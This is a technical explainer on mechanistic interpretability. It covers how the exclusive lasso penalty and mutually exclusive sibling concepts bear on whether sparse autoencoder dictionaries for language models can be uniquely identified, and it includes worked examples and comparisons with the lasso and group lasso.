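# The exclusive lasso and mutually exclusive sibling features in sparse dictionaries

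## Sparse dictionaries, sibling concepts and the question of a unique answer

The exclusive lasso (or elitist lasso) is a penalty for statistical models whose weights fall into groups. It squares the sum of the absolute weights in each group and adds up the squares, so a fit tends to keep one or a few weights per group and set the rest to zero. This suits groups whose members are alternatives. For example, a word that names a dog doesn't also name a cat, and researchers often meet such alternatives when they look for concepts inside language models. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, which extracts a long list of candidate concepts from a model's internal activity, but different runs and settings can produce different lists. Knowing that some concepts exclude one another might settle which list is right. How much it settles depends on what one wants to know, which can be stated using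 terms from the theory of sparse dictionaries.

### Dictionaries, codes and supports

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns each token into a long list of numbers. Such a list is an activation vector, x. A dictionary model writes it as a constant plus a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The offset b and the directions d₁ to dₘ are the same for every input. The directions are called atoms, and together they make up the dictionary. The weights z₁ to zₘ change from one input to the next and form the input's code. The support of the code is the set of atoms with nonzero weights. In most sparse autoencoders the weights are zero or positive, so an atom either contributes to an input or is absent from it.

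Researchers hope that each atom corresponds to a concept and that its weight measures how strongly the input expresses that concept. A model would then represent many more concepts than its vectors have coordinates, which is called superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

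With more atoms than coordinates, the equation has infinitely many solutions for any x it can express, even when the dictionary is known. The assumption of sparsity, that any one input needs only a few concepts from an enormous list, narrows these down. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the example of a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon, which concerns tennis, two named players, a championship match, an event in England and a decisive victory, but almost nothing else in the dictionary. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard artificial data set for testing these methods, with 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions and about 34 atoms active on an average input.

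Sparsity yields a unique code only if the atoms are different enough from one another. Peng and colleagues require that, for some positive constant γ, every weight vector v with at most 2k non-zero entries satisfies ‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖, where D is the matrix whose columns are the atoms. If two codes, each with at most k active atoms, give the same x, then their difference v has at most 2k non-zero entries and Dv = 0. The condition then implies that ‖v‖ is zero, so the two codes are the same. This argument assumes that the dictionary is known, but a language model's dictionary is unknown and has to be learned along with the codes.

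### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

Classical methods solve a new optimisation problem for every input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead uses a small network, the encoder, to compute all the weights in one pass, and a decoder then adds up the weighted atoms. The weights together form the code, and each unit of the code is called a latent. In the original form, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the l1 norm of the code, which is the sum of the absolute weights. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but Barez and colleagues explain that the slope of that count is zero almost everywhere, so it cannot guide training. They also explain that designers hold the atoms to unit length because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking every weight and lengthening every atom to compensate, with no gain in sparsity.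 The l1 penalty also reduces the weights of latents that should be active. Top-k SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest encoder outputs.

Both versions optimize for good reconstruction from few latents, not directly for recovering the true atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, stresses that these are separate goals. In one synthetic experiment it reviews, with 128 known features, a Top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of the features when it could use 20 latents per input, but only 23.4% when it could use 50.

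### An animal and its kinds

Take a token that names an animal. Let the dictionary contain a parent atom, "animal", and three children, "dog", "cat" and "horse". A concept is a child of another if it implies the other, so that "animal" is active whenever "dog" is. Dog, cat and horse are siblings, and together they form a group. They are mutually exclusive if at most one of them is active on any input. A token such as "creature" may activate the parent and no child at all. For the token "dog" the model reads

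x = b + z_animal d_animal + z_dog d_dog

Some evidence suggests that language models arrange such concepts in roughly this way. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) describes an earlier proposal by Park and colleagues, in which the vector for "bird" keeps the animal component and adds a perpendicular refinement. The vectors for "bird" and "fish" then share the animal component and differ only in the refinement. Nava and Wyart tested taxonomies from WordNet, a database of word meanings, on simple word embeddings and on Gemma 2B, a small language model. In both, the leading directions of variation first separated plants from animals, and then birds from fish and flowers from trees. They attribute the pattern to how often words occur near one another, and they find that the refinements are only approximately perpendicular.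 Their Gemma vectors also come from the model's output vocabulary, whereas SAEs usually work on activations in the middle of the network. The sum of "animal" and "dog" is therefore an idealisation, though a reasonable one.

### One cloud, three dictionaries

A two-dimensional example is enough to show how badly a dictionary can fail to be unique. The calculation is derived from the definitions, not taken from a published result.

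Set b to zero and leave out the horse. Let tokens for an unspecified animal lie at a(1, 0), dog tokens at a(1, 1) and cat tokens at a(1, −1), where the strength a is positive and varies from token to token. The cloud consists of three rays from the origin. Here are three dictionaries for it, with the code each assigns to the dog token at (1, 1):

| Dictionary | "animal" | "dog" | "cat" | Weights on (1, 1): animal, dog, cat | l1 norm with unit-length atoms |
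|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 1, 1, 0 | 2.00 |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0, 1, 0 | 1.41 |
| C | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 2, 1, 0 | 3.41 |

Each dictionary reproduces every point exactly, with no negative weights, and never activates its dog and cat atoms together. The dog atom is active on the same tokens in every dictionary. But the dog atom in B is perpendicular to the dog atom in C, and B has no active animal atom on a dog token.

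Dictionary B is an example of absorption, in which a child atom includes the parent's direction and the parent atom is inactive when the child is active. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues coined the term in *A is for Absorption* (2024) after finding cases such as a latent for tokens starting with S that failed to fire on "short" because a latent for "short" already included the S direction.

The step from A to C belongs to a family of transformations that Peng and colleagues have published. For any λ ≥ 0, one can replace d_dog with d_dog − λd_animal and add λz_dog to the weight of the animal atom. The extra terms cancel, so x is unchanged. No weight becomes negative, and both atoms are active on the same inputs as before. C is the case λ = 1. B corresponds to λ = −1, which is outside this range. It subtracts the dog weight from the animal weight, so it works only when the animal weight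 is at least as large as the dog weight.

### What "identifiable" means

A dictionary is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it up to the order and scale of its atoms. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) lists both ambiguities as inherent. The data don't fix the order of the atoms, or their scale, since doubling an atom and halving its weight leaves x unchanged. Where weights may be negative, the sign is arbitrary too. No reordering or rescaling turns A into B or C, so exact reconstruction, non-negative weights and exclusive siblings are not enough, even together, to identify the dictionary behind this cloud.

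Under some conditions, sparse data determine a unique dictionary. According to *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (2011), for almost every dictionary, k + 1 random samples from each possible set of k atoms fix the dictionary and the codes, up to order and scale, with probability one. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues also requires data that include every combination of K atoms, where K is the largest number an input may use. Exclusive siblings violate this requirement, because no token has both "dog" and "cat" in its support. Uniqueness is still possible when some combinations are missing, depending on which ones. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) requires only a suitable selection of supports, such as the rows and columns of a square grid containing the m atoms.

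Identifiability also has a second, weaker sense. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines it as agreement between separate training runs of an SAE, which can be checked even though the true concepts of a real model are unknown. Agreement is necessary for recovering the true concepts, since two conflicting answers cannot both be right, but it is not sufficient, because two runs can make the same mistake. For example, if training favours B over A every time, the runs agree, but the animal atom still does not activate on dogs.

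### Four things to identify

"Does exclusivity make the dictionary identifiable?" runs several questions together, and the animal example pulls them apart.

One may want to know which sibling, "dog", "cat" or "horse", is active on a given token. This is a question about the support of one code, and it makes sense even when the dictionary is already known. One may instead want the sibling directions, the vectors d_dog, d_cat and d_horse, which matter to anyone who plans to add a direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One may also want to know whether the dictionary has a parent atom for "animal", where it points, and whether it is active on all animals or only on those that no child has absorbed. Finally, one may want to know which concepts are siblings. The exclusive lasso requires this grouping in advance (dog, cat and horse belong together, but "dog" and "Tuesday" do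 not), and an SAE does not provide it.

Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer another. A, B and C give the same active sibling but differ in the sibling directions and the parent. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction, counting a direction as recovered if some learned atom points nearly the same way, and an activation pattern as recovered if some learned latent is active on nearly the same inputs. For families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active at a time, their theorem guarantees recovery of only the activation patterns, and only for families that are common enough in the data.

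Measurements on real models show a gap in the opposite direction. Nelson and colleagues trained ordinary Top-k SAEs with different random seeds on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and matched their atoms across runs. Matched atoms had a mean cosine similarity of 0.81, where 1 means the same direction. The supports agreed much less, with atoms active in both runs making up only about 40% of those active in either. They also proved that for some dictionaries two encoders can reconstruct equally well but disagree about supports, so a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes.

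### A fact about the data or a preference in the objective

Exclusivity can be a property of the data or a preference in the objective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build it into their artificial data. When several siblings would fire on the same sample, their generator picks one at random and switches off the others. The siblings are therefore exclusive whatever method is later applied to the samples. An objective can express a preference for exclusivity through a term that penalises codes in which siblings are active together. The exclusive lasso is such a term, and *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) adds a related term to an SAE's training loss to make latents specialise in different regions of an image.

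Concepts can be mutually exclusive in the data without the SAE being trained to prefer exclusive codes, as when a plain l1 SAE is trained on the artificial samples. An SAE can also be trained to prefer exclusive codes when the concepts occur together. For example, the sentence "The dog chased the cat" concerds both animals. If dog is at (1, 0), cat at (0, 1) and the vector for the whole sentence at (1, 1), a code that reflects the sentence's content has two active siblings. But with a third atom at (1, 1), every point in this data set has a code with a single active atom. The same construction works on any finite data set, given one atom for each direction that occurs in it (this is again a derivation, and an easy one). Exclusive codes from an SAE that was penalized for any other kind are therefore poor evidence that the concepts exclude one another.

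The fact that dog and cat never occur together helps only where it rules out a rival dictionary. In the cloud of three rays it rules out none, because A, B and C are all consistent with it. All three also fit the data equally well, but a penalty can still rank them because it also depends on the size of the weights. The ordinary l1 norm puts B first, at 1.41 against 2.00 for A, even though B's animal atom misses every dog.

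## What it means for sibling features to exclude one another

The siblings in a group G are mutually exclusive if, for every x, at most one of them is in S(x), the support of the code for x. A stronger version requires exactly one. This version can hold only where the parent applies, since a token such as "Tuesday" has no species. Even where the parent applies, the list of species must be complete, and each token must be specific enough to identify one species, which "creature" is not.

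Both conditions differ from independence and from negative correlation. The table gives made-up joint probabilities for "dog" and "cat" on tokens about animals.

| Relation | Both | Dog only | Cat only | Neither | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Negatively correlated | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.52 | −0.22 |
| At most one | 0 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.33 |
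| Exactly one | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | −1 |

Two siblings are independent if the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities, here 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Exclusive siblings never occur together, so they can't be independent unless one of them never occurs. Negatively correlated siblings occur together less often than that product, but in the table they still occur together on one animal token in fifty. Exclusivity requires a zero under "both", and "exactly one" requires a zero under "neither" as well.

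A correlation coefficient is a poor test for exclusivity. Under these definitions, two exclusive siblings active with probabilities p and q have a correlation of −√(pq/((1−p)(1−q))). For two species that each appear on one token in a thousand, that is about −0.001, which is hard to tell from zero. Independent siblings that rare would both be active on only about one token in a million, so a small sample would probably contain no joint activation whether the siblings were exclusive or independent.

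A shared parent can even reverse the sign of the correlation between siblings. Suppose 1% of all tokens are about animals, "dog" and "cat" follow the "negatively correlated" row on those tokens, and neither is active elsewhere. Their correlation over all tokens is then about +0.08, because both occur only in text about animals. A better test counts joint activations among the tokens to which the parent concept applies. This test requires labeling those tokens, because absorption can leave the parent latent inactive on many of them.

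### Exclusive animals, overlapping codes

An animal belongs to one species, so species exclude one another in the world. Exclusivity in the code means that at most one species atom is active on a token. The first doesn't imply the second, because a token's vector need not describe a single animal that the model has identified.

In "The dog chased the cat", a language model's attention layers can copy information about the dog into the vector for "cat". If the copy lies along the same direction d_dog, the sibling atoms for dog and cat are both active on a token that names one animal. If the model instead has a separate direction for "a dog came earlier", the atoms for the current animal can remain exclusive.

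Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, encountered this kind of carry-over in an experiment with eight artificial states. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary text while adding one of eight SAE directions to its activations at each token, and then trained a small transformer on the text. The eight directions were arranged in a ring, and each change led to a neighbour. The small model's average vectors for the eight states also formed a ring. But a vector just after a change may still contain the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and that alone would produce a ring. When Jerpelea averaged only over tokens before the first change, the ring vanished from the two main directions of variation. A weaker ring remained in other directions, where the true order of the states fitted better than any of the 2,519 alternatives. Carry-over probably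 explains part of the original pattern but not all.

A wolfdog, a cross between a wolf and a dog, breaks the premise that each animal has one species. A code could activate "wolf" and "dog" together, or the dictionary could contain another sibling, "wolfdog", which restores exclusivity but requires an extra atom. One result favours the code with two active atoms, though it concerns spelling. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, found that tokens with both a leading space and a capital letter had no latent of their own in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. At best, they matched the overlap of two latents.

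Ambiguous words can conflict with exclusivity only when their meanings are siblings. "Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, but a code with both concepts active still has only one bird active. "Buffalo" can mean an American bison or a water buffalo, which are siblings, and the words that show which is meant may come later in the sentence. A model that reads from left to right has to represent "buffalo" before it reaches those words. At that point, a sensible reader would give some probability to both species, even though the writer means only one.

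### A belief spread over several siblings

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied how a model represents this kind of doubt. (The residual stream is the vector for a token that each layer reads and adds to.) They trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a process is in exactly one hidden state at a time and emits a token with each move to the next state. A reader sees only the tokens, so the best it can have is a belief state, which is a probability for every hidden state. If the row vector η holds these probabilities before the token x, the belief afterwards is

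η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability of emitting x while moving from state i to state j. The symbol **1** stands for a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

With three hidden states, every belief is a point in a triangle. The corners represent certainty about one state, and points inside represent uncertainty among all three. For one such process, the theory predicts that the beliefs form a fractal inside the triangle. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs, and the mapped activations reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the pairing of inputs and beliefs, the mapped points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. In another process, where distinct beliefs often lead to the same next-token prediction, distances between the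 model's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31).

The consequence for siblings follows from a short derivation. Suppose that the context makes a dog 70% likely and a cat 30% likely, and that the activation depends linearly on this belief. Then

x = b + z_animal d_animal + 0.7 d_dog + 0.3 d_cat

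Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to an animal being a dog and 30% to it being a cat. Its vector is a weighted average of the vectors it would produce if it were sure of each, so both sibling features are active even though the animal cannot be both. The code has a single active sibling only when the model is certain of one animal. Adding an atom for "70% dog, 30% cat" would restore exclusivity for this input, but beliefs vary continuously, and each new ratio would need another atom.

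*Transformers learn factored representations*, a 2026 paper by some of the same researchers, extends this result to text with several hidden variables at once. If the variables are conditionally independent, it predicts that each has its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, with one dimension fewer than the variable has values. Three species and four actions would then take 2 + 3 = 5 dimensions, whereas the space of joint beliefs has 12. Three siblings would share a plane, which makes their atoms harder to recover from data. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends factored representations to interacting agents.

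Jerpelea's experiment moves the test to natural-looking text. Even an ideal observer, which knew the rules of the ring and the writing model's token probabilities, correctly identified which of the eight exclusive states was current on only 76.2% of tokens. A linear map from the small transformer's activations was correct on 57.7% of tokens and explained 49% of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs. For a control model, trained on text in which a change could lead to any other state, the map still explained 41%, so most of the score came from recognising the current state in the text and only a small part from knowing which states follow which.

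In models trained on ordinary text, nobody knows the hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) builds on Shai and colleagues and on a 2025 study by Piotrowski and colleagues to search for these states in Gemma-2-9B. Levinson clustered the atoms of an SAE by direction, fitted triangles and tetrahedra to each cluster's contribution, and kept 13 clusters with a good fit. Latents that each cover their own region can also trace out a triangle, which Levinson calls tiling, so a triangle does not prove that the model represents a belief. With a genuine blend, the position in the triangle predicts the next token better than the best single latent does, but not under tiling.

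The position did better than the best single latent in 5 of the 13 clusters and in none of three control clusters made from random latents. Four of those five clusters also passed on points inside the shape, where blends lie. The comparison somewhat favours the position, which consists of at least two free numbers while the best latent is only one, but the position had the same advantage in the control clusters and did not do better there. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The clusters that passed on interior points concern properties such as grammatical role and sentence complexity, so it is still unknown whether Gemma blends species in this way.

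### Categories as polytopes

The triangle also appears in an account of categories that starts from a model's output words. A language model ends with a context vector, takes its product with a vector for each word, and turns the products into probabilities. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, first recentre and rescale the word vectors so that they vary equally in all directions. They then define a vector ℓ_bird whose product with a word's vector is the same positive number for every bird word and zero for every other word. Adding ℓ_bird to the context makes all bird words more likely without favouring one bird over another. They represent the category {mammal, bird, fish} by a polytope, which is the set of all points

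p₁ℓ_mammal + p₂ℓ_bird + p₃ℓ_fish, with p₁, p₂, p₃ ≥ 0 and p₁ + p₂ + p₃ = 1

In the work presented in the poster *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, a theorem on hierarchies states that refining "animal" to "bird" adds a vector perpendicular to ℓ_animal, namely ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal. ℓ_animal is also perpendicular to the difference between siblings, ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal. The poster gives a condition under which k siblings form the corners of a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle to k corners. For any probabilities assigned to the siblings, each sibling must have some context vector that gives it its assigned probability.

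Park and colleagues estimated such vectors for 593 noun and 364 verb categories in Gemma-2B. Words left out of the estimation had products close to the predicted values. Adding the direction from "plant" to "animal" shifted the log-odds of animal words against plant words by an average of 5.13, but shifted the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words by an average of only −0.06. The shifts for individual pairs of mammal and reptile words had a standard deviation of 1.22, however, so the separation holds better on average than for individual pairs.

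*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of the work, reports that nonsense categories also form polytopes and show the same right angles, as do animal categories in an untrained model. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are already nearly perpendicular, and the rescaling strengthens the effect. Park replied with new controls in which each category had its own random sample of words. Shuffling the word vectors then destroyed the right angles, whereas the real word vectors kept them. This answers the criticism about hierarchy well, but the polytopes themselves are still uninformative, because any three points not on one line form a triangle. A more informative prediction is that words cluster at the corners, and Park describes them as slightly dispersed.

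The method works only on a model's final layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that it also cannot handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" as a kind of baseball player.

Even an accurate polytope doesn't determine whether sibling features are mutually exclusive. They are if every context vector lies at a corner, because only one sibling is then active at a time. If the vectors fill the interior, the code mixes siblings, much as a belief spreads probability over several possibilities. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) assume the vectors lie at corners, and build an SAE that keeps only one child for each active parent.

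### When siblings form a single feature

Whether the data stay at the corners also decides how many features there are under the definitions of Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. For them, a feature is a function that assigns a vector of one or more dimensions to each input in some set, and it is active on that set. They call it reducible if a rotation and a shift can split its coordinates into parts a and b that satisfy at least one of two conditions. The parts may be statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be. Or the distribution may be a mixture:

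p(a, b) = w p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w) p(a, b), with 0 < w < 1

The term δ(b) means that b is exactly zero on a fraction w of the inputs. The remaining inputs follow a separate distribution, and a and b are never active together. The paper's example is a code for "breed of dog" with one active entry per breed.

Engels and colleagues use "mixture" for a data set in which each input belongs to one component. This is nearly the opposite of a belief that mixes siblings, where each vector combines several of them. By their definition, then, exclusive siblings with a simplex code do not form a genuine multi-dimensional feature, and the group breaks into smaller features.

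The group need not split into its siblings, however. Suppose "dog" is at (−1, 0), "cat" at (1, 0) and "horse" at (0, √3), the corners of an equilateral triangle. The vertical coordinate is zero for dogs and cats, and the horizontal one is zero for horses, so the definition is satisfied. The group then splits into "horse" and a signed axis with dogs at one end and cats at the other. By symmetry, one could instead split off "dog" and leave an axis between cats and horses. The group is therefore reducible, but the definition doesn't single out three sibling atoms.

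If the beliefs instead fill the triangle evenly, the same three siblings form one irreducible two-dimensional feature. The beliefs are not a mixture, because no line contains a positive share of them. No two perpendicular coordinates are independent either, because independent coordinates would fill a rectangle. Engels and colleagues cite the fractal of Shai and colleagues as a clear case of a feature that needs several dimensions.

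Real data rarely meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues also define a mixture index. It is the largest share of inputs that any choice of v and c can bring inside the band

|v·f + c| < ε √(E[(v·f + c)²])

f is the feature's vector, E is the average over inputs, and ε is set to 0.1. A high index suggests a mixture. The index is 2/3 for three equally common siblings at the corners of a triangle, because a line can pass through two corners, and about 0.15 for beliefs spread evenly over the triangle. This report derives both values from the formula.

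Using SAEs, Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which has a lower mixture index than typical clusters of atoms. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use the circle to calculate with days. The days of the week exclude one another as strictly as species do, but the models use the plane the days share rather than seven separate on-off features.

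An SAE can obscure such a plane. Two atoms could span it, but both would have to be active on most inputs, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Engels and colleagues expect the SAE to learn many atoms in the plane instead. If each atom covers its own part of the circle, the latents will look exclusive even though they divide up a single feature.

### Feature rivalry and measured co-occurrence

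Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, examined whether SAE latents with negatively correlated activity signal uncertainty. The study used Gemma-2-2B and PopQA, a collection of short factual questions. Harshavardhan sampled 20 answers to each question and formed two sets of 200 questions, one with widely varying answers and one with consistent answers. The rivalry score for each set at each of 13 layers was the 5th percentile of the correlations across questions between pairs of latents, using up to 300 latents per layer.

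Rivalry was significantly stronger for the uncertain questions at layer 0 (p = 5.3 × 10⁻²⁶) and layer 12 (p = 5.8 × 10⁻⁵), but not at the other 11 layers. These p-values probably overstate the evidence, because the 44,850 pairs come from 300 latents, and pairs that share a latent are not independent observations.

Harshavardhan then took 20 rival pairs at layer 10 and added the difference between their atoms to the model's activations. At the lowest strength, this changed the answer to 20% of questions on average, compared with 14% for a random direction, and it had a larger effect than the random direction in 15 of the 20 pairs. A rivalry score for single questions also predicted whether the answer was correct, with an AUROC of 0.689 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the model's own output probability was a better predictor, at 0.808.

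None of this measures exclusivity, because negatively correlated latents can still be active on the same question, and the study did not select sibling pairs. The score for single questions compares the atom directions of the 50 most active latents on one question, so every pair it compares is active together.

Zhang and colleagues measured how often parent and child latents occur together, but not siblings. They examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 168,964 tokens, using concepts such as "starts with s" and its child "starts with st". As the average number of active latents per input grew, the probability that the parent latent was active when the child was active rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99. The rate for siblings may also depend on this average, so a figure from one SAE would reflect that SAE as much as the concepts. They also found that the weekday latents fell outside the region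 of the "time" latent, so counting only tokens on which a parent latent is active could miss the siblings entirely.

When the parent latent was inactive in the top-k SAEs, it usually had a positive encoder score, but other latents outranked it. Siblings could fail to occur together for the same reason, so a zero under "both" could reflect a small k rather than an exclusion between the concepts.

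## The exclusive lasso compared with the lasso and the group lasso

Top-k selection makes all latents compete for the same k places, even when their concepts are unrelated. The exclusive lasso limits this competition to latents in the same group. It applies the same two norms as the group lasso in reverse order and has almost the opposite effect.

### Three penalties and their unit balls

Each penalty is a term added to the squared reconstruction error. Below, z_G is the vector of weights in group G, with l1 norm ‖z_G‖₁ and Euclidean length ‖z_G‖₂.

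| Penalty | Formula | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | Σᵢ \|zᵢ\| | Sets single weights to zero and ignores the groups |
| Group lasso | Σ_G ‖z_G‖₂ | Sets whole groups to zero and keeps every member of the others |
| Exclusive lasso | ½ Σ_G ‖z_G‖₁² | Sets most members of a group to zero and keeps at least one |

The factor ½ follows *Within Group Variable Selection through the Exclusive Lasso* (Campbell and Allen, 2015) and only changes the scale of the penalty strength. Friedman and Hastie (2010) point out in *A note on the group lasso and a sparse group lasso* that the group lasso gives no sparsity within a group and becomes the lasso if every group has one member. With one-member groups, the exclusive lasso instead becomes the ridge penalty, a sum of squares that shrinks weights but doesn't set them to zero.

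The shape of a penalty's unit ball explains why the penalty sets some weights to zero. Suppose there are three weights, with "dog" and "cat" in one group and "oak" alone in another. The code that minimises the reconstruction error over a ball often lies on a corner or an edge.

The lasso's ball is an octahedron, with corners where a single weight is nonzero. The group lasso's ball is two cones joined at their bases. Its cross-section in the dog–cat plane is a circle, so the penalty does not favour a pure dog over a mixture of dog and cat. The tips of the cones lie on the oak axis, where the dog and cat weights are both zero.

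The exclusive lasso's ball, defined by (|z_dog| + |z_cat|)² + z_oak² ≤ 1, has a diamond cross-section in the dog–cat plane and circular cross-sections in the dog–oak and cat–oak planes. Its surface has ridges where z_dog or z_cat is zero, but it is smooth where both are zero and where z_oak is zero. Campbell and Allen conclude from this shape that the penalty should remove one of the two features that share a group but never the feature that is alone in its group.

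### Where the penalty comes from

The penalty has two origins. Kowalski (2009), in *Sparse regression using mixed norms*, studied the family of penalties that use one norm within groups and another across them. These penalties couple weights that the lasso treats separately. Kowalski and Torrésani (2009), in *Sparsity and persistence*, called the exclusive member of this family the elitist lasso, because it keeps only the coefficients that stand out in each group. They worked on signals such as audio, with a fixed dictionary and groups based on the time and frequency labels of the coefficients. *Structured Sparsity* later generalised their shrinkage rules to more flexible structures.

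Zhou, Jin and Hoi introduced the name "exclusive lasso" in *Exclusive Lasso for Multi-task Feature Selection* (2010), where they sorted documents into categories. Each word's weights across the categories formed a group, so the categories competed for the word. The penalty acted on the weights of a classifier, which were the same for all documents. In a sparse dictionary, the penalty acts on the code, which changes with every token. This use is closer to the signal model of Kowalski and Torrésani.

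Mutually exclusive variables call for the exclusive lasso only if the penalty acts on the variables themselves, rather than on their weights. The 2011 survey *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* illustrates the group lasso with a symptom encoded as several binary variables, one for each level. A patient presumably has one level at a time, so the variables exclude one another. But a model that uses the symptom needs a weight for every level, so the group lasso is the right choice because it keeps or drops these weights together.

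The notation does not reliably distinguish the group lasso from the exclusive lasso. The survey writes ℓ1/ℓ2 for the group lasso, while Kong, Fujimaki and colleagues (2014), in *Exclusive Feature Learning on Arbitrary Structures via ℓ1,2-norm*, use the same symbol for the exclusive lasso. Readers can tell which penalty is meant by checking which norm the formula applies inside the group.

### The products of pairs

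For non-negative weights, the penalty on one group of three siblings expands to

½(z_dog + z_cat + z_horse)² = ½(z_dog² + z_cat² + z_horse²) + z_dog z_cat + z_dog z_horse + z_cat z_horse

The squared terms are the ridge penalty. Each product is zero unless both of its siblings are active, so the products make siblings compete. No product joins members of different groups, so a dog feature doesn't compete with an oak feature.

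The exclusive lasso gives a mixture the same penalty as a pure code with the same total. The code (1, 0) has a penalty of ½. The code (0.5, 0.5) also has a penalty of ½, with ¼ from its squares and ¼ from its product. The squares alone would penalize the mixture less than the pure code, and the product exactly makes up the difference.

The competition is visible in the penalty added by switching a sibling on. The table gives this added penalty per unit for the first small amount of "cat", at penalty strength L. The values are slopes derived from the three formulas.

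| Penalty | All siblings silent | "Dog" already has weight 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | L | L |
| Group lasso | L | 0 |
| Exclusive lasso | 0 | 2L |

When the dog feature is already active, the group lasso puts no marginal penalty on activating its sibling, the cat feature, while the exclusive lasso puts a marginal penalty on it proportional to the dog feature's weight. If no feature in the group is active, the exclusive lasso puts no marginal penalty on the first one to activate, which causes a problem discussed below.

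The same slopes appear in the optimality conditions that Campbell and Allen give for the exclusive lasso. Let r = x − b − Dz be the residual, the part of the activation vector that the code leaves unexplained. At the best code, every atom dᵢ in a group G satisfies

|dᵢ·r| = L‖z_G‖₁ if zᵢ ≠ 0, and |dᵢ·r| ≤ L‖z_G‖₁ if zᵢ = 0

All active siblings in a group therefore have correlations of the same magnitude with the residual, and another sibling can become active only if its correlation reaches that magnitude. The lasso has the same conditions with the fixed number L in place of L‖z_G‖₁, so the exclusive lasso behaves like a lasso whose threshold rises with the group's activity.

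### The shrinkage step for one group

If the atoms are perpendicular and have unit length, the code has an explicit formula. Let yᵢ be the size of the product of atom dᵢ with x − b, which is the weight the atom would get without a penalty. The problem then separates into one small problem per group:

minimise ½ Σᵢ (zᵢ − yᵢ)² + (L/2)(Σᵢ |zᵢ|)²

Suppose that k members survive, and let T be the sum of their final weights. Setting the slope to zero for a survivor gives zᵢ = yᵢ − LT. Adding this up over the survivors gives T = S − kLT, where S is the sum of their original magnitudes, so T = S/(1 + kL). Each survivor therefore loses

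t = LT = L·S/(1 + kL)

and every member with a magnitude of t or less becomes zero. Kowalski and Torrésani published this rule and credit Kowalski with a more general result. To find k, one sorts the magnitudes from largest to smallest. A member survives if its magnitude is greater than L times the sum of the amounts by which the larger members exceed it.

An example with L = 1 has two groups, with magnitudes (3, 1, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.1). In the first group, the gap between the first and second members is 2, which is more than the second member's magnitude of 1, so only the first member stays nonzero, and it shrinks by t = 3/2. In the second group, the gap is 0.1, exactly the second member's magnitude, so the second member is just small enough to be set to zero.

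| Penalty, L = 1 | (3, 1, 0.5) becomes | (0.2, 0.1) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Group lasso | (2.06, 0.69, 0.34) | (0, 0) |
| Exclusive lasso | (1.5, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0) |

The lasso subtracts 1 from every magnitude and stops at zero. The group lasso multiplies a whole group by 1 − L/‖y_G‖₂, or by zero if that factor is negative. For the first group, ‖y_G‖₂ is 3.20, so all three members keep about 69% of their magnitude.

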